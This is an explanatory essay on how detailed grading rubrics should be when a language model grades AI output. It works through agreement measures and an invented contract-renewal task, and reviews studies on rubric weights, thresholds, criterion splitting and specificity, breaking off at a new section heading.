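# How detailed should grading criteria be when a language model is the judge?

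## Judges, rubrics and measures of agreement

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that grades the output of another AI system. Some papers call it an "autorater", and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". The output might be one answer, a long report, a piece of code, or all the files an AI system produces in an hour of work. Developers use judges to compare models and to notice when a change has made a product worse. Some also use the judge's scores to train the next model to produce work that the judge rates highly.

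People could do this grading, and experts are still the usual standard for assessing model judges, but human graders are slow and expensive. Code can check cheaply and consistently whether a program runs or a figure matches, but it handles work that can be right in many ways poorly. Anthropic's practical guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends code wherever it is adequate and a language model where it isn't, and warns that a model's verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human experts. Model judges therefore grade the work whose quality is hardest to reduce to a test, which is also the work for which it is hardest to write grading criteria.

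### What a judge receives and returns

Definitions of an LLM judge still differ, according to the literature review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), but they share a basic structure. The review treats a judge as a function whose inputs are one or more outputs to grade, a set of evaluation criteria and, optionally, a reference, such as a working program for a coding task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) adds the original task to the inputs and makes the criteria optional too, along with any weights, reference material and formatting requirements. A developer can therefore ask for a grade without giving any criteria, leaving the judge to rely on its own standard.

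The judge returns a score or label for a single output (pointwise grading), a preference between two outputs (pairwise) or a ranking of several (listwise). It may also return an explanation.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reproduces the prompt for a judge that decides whether a model succeeded at a task. The judge sees the task and the submission, and may also receive further criteria. The prompt instructs the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" and to ignore length. The judge writes brief reasoning, then "Yes" or "No".

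A judge needs more material to grade an agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a file reader or a search engine. The record of those steps, including the tool calls and intermediate results, is the agent's trajectory (some developers say "transcript" or "trace"). Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A judge that reads only the final message cannot tell whether the reservation exists.

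Some judges also gather evidence. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that do digital office work, distinguishes ordinary LLM judges from "agent judges", which open files, call tools and inspect the agent's trajectory. One banking benchmark in the survey gives the judge the same tools as the agent under test, so the judge can run code to check spreadsheet formulas. Tools help when the evidence is scattered over many files, but they also introduce new kinds of error, since the judge can skip a check or reach a different verdict on another run.

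A judge's verdict can take several forms. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading framework in which the judge answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" for each yes/no criterion and adds a sentence or two of explanation that cites evidence. The framework includes "cannot assess" because a submission sometimes lacks the information a criterion calls for, and a forced yes or no would hide that. It also allows ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, and unordered categories, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long". The explanations are useful for audits, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that a model may compose them after the fact and that they do not replace human review.

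A language model assigns a probability to each score it might print, and a researcher can average the possible scores, weighted by probability, instead of using the printed one. If a judge puts 70% on a 4 and 30% on a 3, the averaged score is 3.7. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) score essays this way in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*.

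### Criteria and rubrics

A criterion is one statement or question on which the judge gives one verdict. A rubric is the full set of criteria for a task, plus any weights and descriptions of what earns each score. In Anthropic's example rubric for a customer-support agent handling a refund, one criterion is that the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, and another is that it explained the resolution clearly.

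The term "rubric" comes from education. Brookhart's 2013 handbook, *How to Create and Use Rubrics for Formative Assessment and Grading*, defines a rubric as a coherent set of criteria for student work that describes levels of performance quality. By that definition, a list of yes/no items is a checklist rather than a rubric, because it describes no levels. Researchers who work on LLM judges use "rubric" for both.

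Huynh and colleagues also take the terms "holistic" and "analytic" from Brookhart. In holistic grading, the judge applies all the criteria at once and gives one overall verdict. In analytic grading, it gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and a rule combines them. A holistic grade can still rest on a long, detailed rubric.

Huynh and colleagues use essay data that has both overall grades and grades for separate qualities of the same texts. One dataset gives each student essay a single overall score. A later dataset returns to those essays and, for one of the writing prompts, scores ideas, organization, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions separately. The two rubrics differ slightly in what they cover, because the first excludes conventions (spelling, punctuation and the like) and the second includes them. Choosing the parts of a grade can easily change what the grade measures.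 Huynh and colleagues therefore add a second test bed without this problem, a set of model outputs that three experts graded both on an overall scale from 1 to 5 and by yes/no questions about each part of the instruction.

### Measuring agreement

Reliability is how consistently repeated gradings, or different judges, give the same verdict. Validity is how well the score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Neither guarantees the other. A judge can be consistent and wrong, for example. Some statisticians define reliability more narrowly. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, use "agreement" for how close two assessments are, and reserve "reliability" for how well an assessment distinguishes between patients in a population.

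Raw agreement is the simplest measure: the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two judges who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything, whether or not either of them has looked at the work. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement to expect by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

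Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. In Cohen's version, chance agreement is the agreement expected if each judge passed answers at random at its own pass rate.

Suppose two judges each pass 80 of 100 items and disagree on 20. Then both pass the same 70, both fail the same 10, and each passes 10 that the other fails. Raw agreement is 0.80. With biased coins, both would pass an item with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which puts chance agreement at 0.68. So

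$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.12}{0.32} = 0.375$$

Vanbelle and colleagues suggest reading kappa from the side of disagreement, which I think most readers will find easier.

The two judges here disagree on 20% of the items. Chance alone would produce disagreement on 32%, so they disagree three eighths less often than they would by chance.

F1 is calculated separately for each verdict. For "pass", it is twice the number of items that both judges pass, divided by the sum of their passes: 2 × 70 / (80 + 80) = 0.875. For "fail", it is 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 0.50. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, about 0.69. The rare verdict counts as much as the common one, so a judge cannot score well by getting only the common one right.

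The table sets the worked example beside two other invented cases with the same raw agreement.

| Verdicts on 100 items | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge passes 80; they disagree on 20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 | 0.69 |
| Each judge passes 50; they disagree on 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| One judge passes 80; the other passes all 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.44 |

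In the last row one judge never fails anything. Its verdicts carry no information, and raw agreement still comes out at 80%.

Real judges also show a gap between raw agreement and kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade three AI research systems' answers to 65 questions, using 931 yes/no criteria. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, and kappa was 0.53. Raw agreement was slightly lower than in the worked example, but kappa was much higher because chance agreement, as implied by these figures, was only about 54%. Comparing the two pairs of judges by raw agreement alone would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

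Kappa in this basic form treats scores as unordered categories, so a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts as much as one between 1 and 5. For scores on a scale, Huynh and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which measures how often two graders put pairs of essays in the same order. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four essays make six pairs, so if the judge's ranking differs from the human's by one swap of neighbours, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Huynh and colleagues use a variant that allows for ties, which are common when scores run only from 1 to 5.

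The study uses tau because LLM judges often use a scale differently from people, bunching their scores together or shifting them up or down. A judge that marks every essay exactly one point below the human grader never matches the human score, yet its tau is 1. Tau is therefore suitable when the scores are used to rank essays, but a high tau doesn't show that the judge and the human would agree on which essays clear a fixed pass mark. With GPT-4o as the judge and the original holistic rubrics, tau between judge and human was 0.437, 0.695 and 0.629 on the study's three writing prompts.

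### A contract to renew

Consider an invented task. A company's contract with a supplier is coming up for renewal, and an agent must recommend whether to renew it. The agent works from a folder that holds the contract, the supplier's invoices, an email thread and two versions of the company's purchasing policy. It writes a recommendation, which an LLM judge then grades. Here is one criterion the company might give the judge:

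> The recommendation is sound and follows company policy.

And here is another:

> It states the notice deadline in the contract.

The notice deadline is the last day the company can tell the supplier it does not want to renew. To apply the second criterion, the judge takes the date from the contract and looks for it in the recommendation, so two judges with the same folder should rarely disagree. But a recommendation can give the correct date and still advise the company to renew on terms its policy forbids.

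The first criterion would catch that mistake, as well as an overcharge in the invoices that nobody thought to list in advance. But the judge then has to work out which version of the policy applies and how good a recommendation must be to count as sound. The first criterion also takes a minute to write and can be reused for the next contract, whereas only someone who knows this contract would see that the notice deadline matters.

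Most real rubrics mix the two kinds of criteria, and a company that writes a rubric has to choose how much of each to use. What does it gain and lose as it moves from the first kind to the second?

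## Why broad criteria invite subjective grading

The criterion "The recommendation is sound and follows company policy" doesn't specify which features of the recommendation count, how much each one counts, or how good each has to be. A judge must settle all three to reach a verdict, so it applies its own standard. Because standards differ between judges, two careful judges can notice the same things in a recommendation and still return opposite verdicts.

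Suppose the agent in the contract task advises the company to renew for one year at €60,000. It gives the right notice deadline and applies the current purchasing policy, which requires a comparison with market prices. For the comparison it uses one competitor's quote, ten months old, from the email thread. It overlooks a €900 delivery that the supplier billed twice. Renewing is still the right decision. A judge could defend any of these readings:

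- "Sound" refers to the decision. Renewing is right and the agent compared prices, so the recommendation passes.
- A recommendation about a supplier should rest on what the supplier has actually charged. The agent missed a double charge, so the recommendation fails.
- The decision is what matters, but one old quote is not a comparison with market prices. The recommendation breaks the policy, so it fails.

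The judges all read the folder correctly but disagree about whether the invoices count at all and how much evidence a price comparison needs. They could also disagree about how much weight to give a problem. For example, a judge might count the double charge but still pass the recommendation because €900 is small compared with €60,000.

### When the rubric leaves out the weights

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show that missing weights can leave a result open even when everyone agrees on the verdict for each criterion. Their example compares two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One answer names two travel options and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within 12 words. The rubric has one criterion for each of these four features and no weights. If the two criteria that the fuller answer meets have weights of 0.35 each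 and the other two have 0.15 each, the fuller answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights swapped, it loses by the same margin.

To put this generally, let $x_k$ be +1 if only the first answer meets criterion $k$, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they do equally well. With weights $w_k$, the first answer wins when

$$\sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

A rubric supports a winner between two answers only if the same answer has the higher weighted total under every set of weights the rubric allows. If the rubric requires every criterion to count but doesn't say how much, the winner must do at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Otherwise, the judge has to choose the weights itself.

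Pan and colleagues then tested what models do in such cases. They gave six open-weight models, which anyone can download, a list showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. They told the models to declare the result undetermined if the criteria conflicted, and not to count up the criteria. All six models handled every case without a conflict correctly. On the 1,345 conflicts, they picked a winner anyway between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a model kept its choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and each time it had chosen the answer that won on more criteria, the same result the forbidden counting would give.

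Models that reasoned before answering did this in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot recover a weighting that nobody wrote down. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the answers themselves and left the trade-offs unspecified. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, it picked a winner without stating the trade-off it had assumed.

These results complicate the argument. The models differed greatly in how often they filled the gap, but their stable choices all filled it the same way. Two judges with the same habit will agree because of that habit rather than because of the rubric.

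### When the rubric leaves out the threshold

Experts also disagree when a rubric doesn't say how much is enough. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three certified examiners and 26 LLM judges grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. All of them had the same question, model answer and official grading regulation.

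The examiners and the LLM judges gave similar scores on the ten answers to two of the questions, but the examiners disagreed on the remaining question. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decides the case, and the regulation does not specify how many points to deduct for that omission. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles more than two graders and ordered scores. Among the examiners, alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers and −0.34 on the five answers to the disputed question.

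These examiners had written the questions and the model answers, so ignorance of the law does not explain their disagreement. The sample is small and the disagreement comes from one question, but it can be traced to a specific gap in the rubric. None of the 26 LLM judges consistently gave the strict examiner's scores, and 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners.

### Four sources of disagreement

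Vague wording is only one reason why two judges might disagree, and the others respond differently to a more explicit criterion.

| Source of disagreement | Example from the contract task | Can a more explicit criterion remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | One judge takes "sound" to cover the invoices; another does not | Largely, by listing what to check |
| Missing information | One judge knows that the company accepts a single quote for small contracts; another has only the written policy | Only if the criterion supplies the missing fact |
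| Different strictness | Both judges look for a price comparison; one accepts an old quote and the other does not | Partly, by setting a threshold |
| Professional opinion | Two experienced buyers disagree about whether to renew or invite new bids | No, though it can make both grade by one view |

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a method for finding bad criteria that treats disagreement between judges as a sign that a clause can be read in more than one way. If the judges disagree because one of them lacks a fact, rewording the clause won't help unless the new wording includes that fact.

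*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that missing information is a common problem. Its judges came closest to human raters where the description of a score level pointed to something visible in the text. They fell short where the description's meaning seemed to depend on something the raters knew, such as how a typical learner's essay reads. The paper offers this explanation tentatively, because shared training or a reluctance to give top scores could produce the same shortfall. A judge that hasn't been told a company's unwritten rules would lack information in a similar way.

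How strictly to apply a criterion is harder to write down. A company can require quotes less than three months old, which rules out a ten-month-old quote. It could also define what counts as a quote, but the judge would still have to decide whether a given document qualifies. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that borderline cases need interpretation even under a fairly detailed rubric.

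Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Vague standards and differences in strictness probably explain some of that, but we can't tell from the figure how much was honest disagreement about what makes research good.

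An explicit criterion can keep graders' differences of opinion from affecting the grades. If the Thai regulation specified how many points to deduct for omitting the decisive provision, all three examiners could apply the rule and their scores would be closer, though at least one of them might still think the rule was wrong. The rubric's author would have made the decision once, in writing, where others can challenge it. This makes grading more consistent, but it doesn't show that the author chose correctly.

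### Do judges agree less on broader criteria?

If the argument is right, agreement should fall as criteria leave more to the judge. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a language model to write research plans and asked machine-learning experts whether the plans had improved. For each of 100 research goals, three experts used five criteria to compare a plan from the trained model with one from the original model. Three LLM judges also graded the plans.

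On "Addresses Requirements", which concerns the requirements in the research goal, the judges matched the majority of the experts 78–84% of the time. On "Clear Execution", which concerns how clear a plan makes what to do, how and why, they matched it only 50–66% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to the first criterion being more objective. (These figures compare each judge with the expert majority, so they do not show how often the experts agreed among themselves.)

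The gap looks much less convincing after a correction for chance:

| Judge | Addresses Requirements: agreement | Kappa | Clear Execution: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 83.6% | 0.33 | 65.8% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.26 | 50.0% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.0% | −0.09 | 64.1% | 0.22 |

The experts preferred the trained model's plan on "Addresses Requirements" in 77% of comparisons, so a judge that usually favoured the trained model would often agree with them even without reading closely. For GPT-5-Thinking, the figures imply chance agreement of about 76% on "Addresses Requirements" and 49% on "Clear Execution". Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is the same on both criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4 does better on "Clear Execution", the supposedly subjective one. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro does better on "Addresses Requirements", as expected.

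The same study provides better evidence by comparing the judges with one another. The judges graded plans against ten specific rubric items per research goal, and for each item they checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. Kappa between pairs of judges was 0.57 to 0.63 on whether the plan did what the item required, but only about 0.20 to 0.35 on whether it had overlooked flaws or justified its choices well. A judge looking for overlooked flaws must decide what counts as a flaw and how serious it has to be, so we would expect lower agreement there if broad criteria invite subjective grading.

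Rao and Callison-Burch found a weaker version of this pattern when they compared two judges and sorted the criteria by keyword. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria that called for critical analysis, against 21.5% overall. But disagreement was lowest, at 14.3%, on criteria about depth, which seems like a broad notion. It was highest, at 36.7%, on criteria that included a quantity, though that figure rests on only 30 verdicts. Keywords are a crude way to tell broad criteria from narrow ones. All of these comparisons are also between criteria on different subjects. Showing that breadth itself causes disagreement would take experiments that vary the rubric's wording while the judges grade the same work.

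### Explicit criteria and strict judges

After comparing the plans, the experts in the co-scientist study marked whether each plan met each specific rubric item. They had instructions to be strict and to fail an item if the plan had any weakness relevant to it. Their guidelines for a pass covered the same seven points as the judges' guidelines.

The LLM judges agreed with the experts 89–98% of the time on items that most of the experts failed, but only 22–49% of the time on items that most of them passed. Goel and colleagues report that the experts were generally lenient despite the instructions, and passed items that a plan addressed imperfectly. "Be strict" is itself a broad instruction, since a grader still has to decide which weaknesses justify failing an item.

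LLM judges differ from one another in the same way. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used judges' scores to train a small model on medical and scientific questions, then looked at answers on which two judges disagreed sharply. One question was whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential item in the rubric was a clear statement that nobody should. The answer concluded that doing so could be justified. On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave it 1.96 and GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99.

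Another answer had to name both the hormone motilin and the migrating motor complex, a pattern of gut contractions. It named only the hormone. GPT-4o-mini again gave the higher score, 4.00, while the other judge gave 2.63.

Liu and colleagues examined 25,600 answers from four training runs and selected the quarter on which the judges' ratings differed by more than a chosen threshold. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating on 99.6% of these answers, and the researchers conclude that it applies rubric items more leniently. These rubric items are not vague, and if ambiguity were causing the disagreement, one would expect each judge to give the higher rating some of the time.

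However, the prompt had the judges give one overall rating instead of grading each item separately. It listed the items without weights or any label marking an item as essential, so each judge had to decide how much a failed item should lower the rating. This may explain some of the difference. Still, a rating of 4.99 includes almost no penalty. GPT-4o-mini either missed the contradiction or treated it as practically irrelevant, and a separate yes/no verdict on that item would have shown which.

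These differences matter when a developer trains on the scores. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with the same medical rubrics under five different judges. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the best and worst judge was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. Averaging two judges' ratings did not reliably help. Models trained with two of the judges separately scored 0.296 and 0.338, while a model trained on the average of their ratings scored 0.307. Discarding the answers on which those two judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347.

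### Is expert agreement a ceiling?

Experts also disagree about explicit criteria. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 finance and law tasks, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria written by a professional in the field. Each criterion had to test one thing, be true or false of an answer, contain all the information needed to grade it, and be objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict. Independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid.

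Two experts and several LLM judges then graded answers to 101 of the tasks:

| Grader | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert (with the other expert) | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The experts' kappa was 0.589, well short of full agreement, even though Akyürek and colleagues had carefully controlled the wording. Experts can evidently agree that a criterion belongs in the rubric but disagree about whether an answer meets it.

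Researchers often treat the agreement between experts as the most that an LLM judge could achieve. On that view, o4-mini has reached the limit at 0.603. But expert agreement is not a limit in the mathematical sense. Suppose there is a common standard under which half of all answers pass, and two experts each depart from it independently on 10% of verdicts. They give the same verdict when both follow the standard or both depart from it:

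$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

A judge that always follows the standard agrees with each expert 90% of the time. Kappa is then 0.64 between the experts and 0.80 between the judge and either expert. A judge can therefore agree with experts more than they agree with each other by making fewer mistakes. The PRBench figures don't show that o4-mini has done this, because its lead in kappa is only 0.014 and the experts are slightly ahead on macro F1.

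A single figure for expert agreement can also obscure where experts disagree. The examiners' alpha over all 15 Thai answers was 0.36, which describes neither the ten answers on which they largely agreed nor the disputed question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that a developer who picks the judge that agrees best with a panel will tend to get one that follows the majority's reading and leaves out the minority's. They also chose not to hold a calibration session, in which examiners compare grades on sample answers and settle their differences in advance, though this might have raised agreement considerably. Expert agreement is better treated as a baseline for a particular rubric and amount of preparation.

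### What an overall judgment can catch

People often recognise faults they would not have thought to list. An experienced buyer who reads the whole recommendation may catch the double charge without a criterion about invoices, and may notice that a full year's renewal makes little sense for a project that ends in March.

In the co-scientist study, experts gave each plan an overall score before they saw the rubric items, and were told not to change it afterwards. On average, both the overall scores and the rubric items favored the trained model's plans. The experts preferred these plans to the original model's 70% of the time, and judged that they met 80% of the rubric items, compared with 74% for the original model's plans.

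When the experts compared whole plans for feasibility, though, the trained model won only 36% of the time. Its plans had become more complicated. The model that graded plans during training missed this. It checked efficiency for every rubric item, yet rated the plans as increasingly efficient. A stronger LLM judge using the same guidelines found that they were becoming less efficient. The study shows that a broad comparison by experts can expose a fault that a weak judge misses item by item. Because the guidelines already covered efficiency, it does not quite show that experts notice unlisted qualities.

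Explicit items can also lead a judge to penalise good work. The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. A good plan could leave out what the other items required, or do it differently, and a strict judge would still mark it down. An expert giving an overall score can ignore items that don't matter for that plan.

A broad criterion leaves the judge to supply the standard, so its value to a company depends on who is judging. An experienced buyer has seen many contracts go wrong and can draw on that experience. An LLM judge may know a lot about contracts in general, but it can also fall back on a habit such as counting up criteria, as the models did in the tests by Pan and colleagues.

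## What makes a criterion fine-grained

A developer who calls a rubric "fine-grained" might mean any of five things: the rubric has many criteria, the criteria fit only one task, they concern things the judge can point to in the output, they have several score levels, or the judge sees them one at a time. These are separate choices. Here is the broad criterion from the contract task with one choice changed in each row:

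| Choice | New version |
|---|---|
| Number of criteria | "The recommendation is sound." "The recommendation follows company policy." |
| Specificity | "The advice on renewing this supplier's contract is sound and follows the current purchasing policy." |
| Observability | "The recommendation gives a reason for its advice and quotes a passage of company policy that supports it." |
| Score levels | "Rate from 1 to 4 how sound the recommendation is and how well it follows company policy." |
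| Presentation | The judge decides in one prompt whether the recommendation is sound, and in another whether it follows company policy. |

(Presentation only becomes a choice once there are at least two criteria.)

Splitting the criterion in two leaves the judge with all the decisions it had before. Mentioning the current policy settles which of the two versions in the folder applies, but the judge still has to decide what "sound" means. The observable version is much easier to apply and would work for any contract, so a criterion can be observable without being specific. But it measures something different, since the agent could pass by quoting the clause on price comparisons and comparing the price with one ten-month-old quote.

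The other criterion from the contract task, "It states the notice deadline in the contract", is more specific and more observable than the broad one. If judges agreed more on it, we wouldn't know which difference was responsible. Most experiments on rubric detail have this problem, because researchers tend to change several things at once.

### Splitting one grade into several

According to *MADRAG* (2026), which describes an essay-grading system built on language models, writing teachers typically prefer separate scores for qualities such as ideas, organization and conventions because they give more targeted feedback. More targeted feedback does not mean that raters agree on the scores. In the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a large collection of graded student essays, trained raters frequently differ by more than one point on a single quality.

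Huynh and colleagues took their essays from the same collection. They expected LLM judges to agree with people more on separate criteria than on an overall grade, because each decision would be simpler. Their second test bed had five model outputs for each of 50 instructions. A yes/no question might be whether every chapter in a list has a description, and under the grading rules even a minor inaccuracy means "no".

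Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, graded the work in four ways: with one overall verdict, with all the criteria in a single prompt, with each criterion in its own prompt, and with each criterion in its own prompt plus three graded examples and, for the essays, some background on the assignment. The table gives Kendall's tau between judge and human grades. The essay rows show ranges because each quality has its own tau.

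| Task and judge | One overall verdict | All criteria in one prompt | One prompt per criterion | One prompt per criterion, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.470 | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |
| Essay prompt 1, GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.388–0.464 | 0.362–0.497 | 0.472–0.554 |
| Essay prompt 1, Llama | 0.576 | 0.477–0.559 | 0.491–0.559 | 0.487–0.552 |
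| Essay prompt 4, GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.595–0.696 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.639–0.698 |
| Essay prompt 4, Llama | 0.700 | 0.573–0.693 | 0.630–0.698 | 0.621–0.701 |
| Essay prompt 6, GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.510–0.652 | 0.524–0.610 | 0.546–0.676 |
| Essay prompt 6, Llama | 0.666 | 0.496–0.648 | 0.542–0.680 | 0.547–0.694 |

Both judges did badly on the instruction-following questions when they answered them all in one prompt. The questions and the experts' answers were the same as with separate prompts, so only the presentation can explain the difference. Huynh and colleagues found that the judges leaned heavily towards "yes" in the single prompt. With separate prompts, the spread of answers was much closer to the experts'.

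Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which a grader who has formed a view of the work tends to give later verdicts that agree with it. Researchers who study human graders describe a related bias, the halo effect, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines as an overall impression influencing the scores for separate qualities.

The same pattern is weaker for the essays. Separate prompts raised agreement on 12 of the 13 essay qualities with Llama, but on only 8 with GPT-4o. The order of the criteria may also matter. On essay prompts 4 and 6, content comes first in the list, and GPT-4o graded it better in the combined prompt than in a separate one (0.696 against 0.673, and 0.652 against 0.610). Language comes third, and GPT-4o graded it worse in the combined prompt (0.595 against 0.627, and 0.510 against 0.524).

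It is less clear whether to split the overall grade at all. On essay prompt 1, GPT-4o's tau with examples was higher for all five qualities than its 0.437 for the overall grade. But most of that gain came from the examples and background. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was 0.449 with separate prompts alone and 0.535 with the examples and background added. On prompts 4 and 6 the gain was small or absent, and on prompt 1 Llama did better with the overall grade than with any of the separate criteria.

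Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helps when the holistic rubric is complicated. The rubric for prompt 1 has six score levels, covers elaboration, organization, fluency and audience awareness, and warns that an essay may be strong in one and weak in another. The rubrics for prompts 4 and 6 are simpler, so splitting them may add more work than it removes. This explanation is plausible for GPT-4o, but it doesn't account for Llama, which did best with the same complicated rubric on prompt 1.

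The columns are also hard to compare. The study measures the overall verdicts against human overall grades, and the separate verdicts against human grades for each quality. For the essays, different people gave the two sets of grades. A higher tau for organization might only mean that organization is easier to grade. The study tests for statistically significant differences among the ways of presenting separate criteria, and among the holistic prompts, but not between the two groups.

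In a fairer test in an appendix, Huynh and colleagues combine the judge's separate verdicts and compare the result with the human overall grades. On essay prompt 1, GPT-4o reached at most 0.401 this way, against 0.437 for its overall verdict. On the instruction-following task it reached 0.474 with separate prompts, against 0.536. Even a judge that matched the experts on every question would gain little here, because the experts' own yes/no answers, combined in the same way, had a tau of only 0.534 with their overall scores. Some of the mismatch comes from the combining rule, which counts every question equally.

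These judges are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, and a stronger model may be able to answer a list of questions without becoming biased towards "yes".

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) had 15 open-weight models grade German students' written answers in economics and medicine, using hundreds of combinations of model and prompt. For one economics task, they wrote prompts that asked only about coherence or only about the number of arguments. Compared with prompts that covered all the criteria, the single-criterion prompts slightly improved grading on coherence but not on the number of arguments.

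In medicine, where each task had 12 to 20 criteria, the best results most often came from prompts that asked about one criterion at a time. But those prompts included the earlier exchanges, so the judge's overall impression could still carry over from one criterion to the next. On this evidence, separate prompts may help more with long lists of criteria than with short ones.

### Criteria written for one task

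A criterion such as "the answer is complete" fits nearly every task, and nearly every decent answer meets it. A more specific criterion should be better at telling answers apart. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested this with medical questions from HealthBench, for which physicians had written rubrics. Judges of several sizes from the Qwen family of models had to prefer a good answer to a bad one, with four levels of guidance:

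- no rubric, so the judge gave a single score
- five general criteria: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following
- 37 criteria that many questions share
- criteria that physicians wrote for the particular question

With each rubric, the judge considered one criterion at a time and answered yes or no, so presentation stayed the same. The criteria written for the question consistently gave the highest accuracy across the judges. The 37 shared criteria also did better than no rubric. The judges often marked both answers as meeting the coarser criteria, which produced many ties.

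In one question, someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric gives 10 points for saying that staff will arrange an urgent transfer to the nearest centre that can handle the case, and deducts 10 for recommending manoeuvres that a person in labour could never perform on herself. A judge given only the criterion "context awareness" would have to identify both considerations without help.

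But I think the experiment makes specific criteria look better than they are. The good answers came from physicians. To get bad ones, Dhole had a model answer each question while following the rubrics of other, randomly chosen questions. An answer about labour written to satisfy a rubric about a sprained ankle will almost always fail the labour criteria, yet it may still communicate clearly. A company usually has to choose between two answers that both address the right question, and specific criteria could have a much smaller advantage in that case.

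The ties may also result from the small number of criteria. Five equally weighted yes/no criteria allow only six different totals, so ties are common whatever the criteria are about. A longer list allows more totals. To separate the effect of the number of criteria from the effect of their specificity, a researcher would have to compare lists of equal length, such as ten general criteria and ten specific ones.

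Specific criteria should help most when the judge lacks knowledge that the task requires. Research on people offers some support for this. In a 2017 study cited by Huynh and colleagues, Wu and Quinn found that more specific instructions and concrete examples made human raters more accurate when the raters lacked such knowledge.

Specific criteria take more work to write, so Dhole also tested whether a model could write them. Physicians' answers to 300 questions averaged 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics, on a scale where 1 means an answer earned every available point and lost none. The same answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote from the question alone.

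The model's rubric for the labour question suggests one reason. It takes off 5 points if the answer "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", even though a good answer should avoid this. Four more of its ten criteria also penalise answers for doing the right thing. An answer that met all ten would score zero, gaining 17 points and losing 17. These criteria are quite specific, but a developer who used them without reading them would penalise good answers.

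The results improved when the model first saw 20 physician-written rubrics for similar questions. The average score was then 0.408, and the correlation with scores from the physicians' own rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. That still leaves considerable disagreement about which answers are better.

### Criteria that point to something in the output

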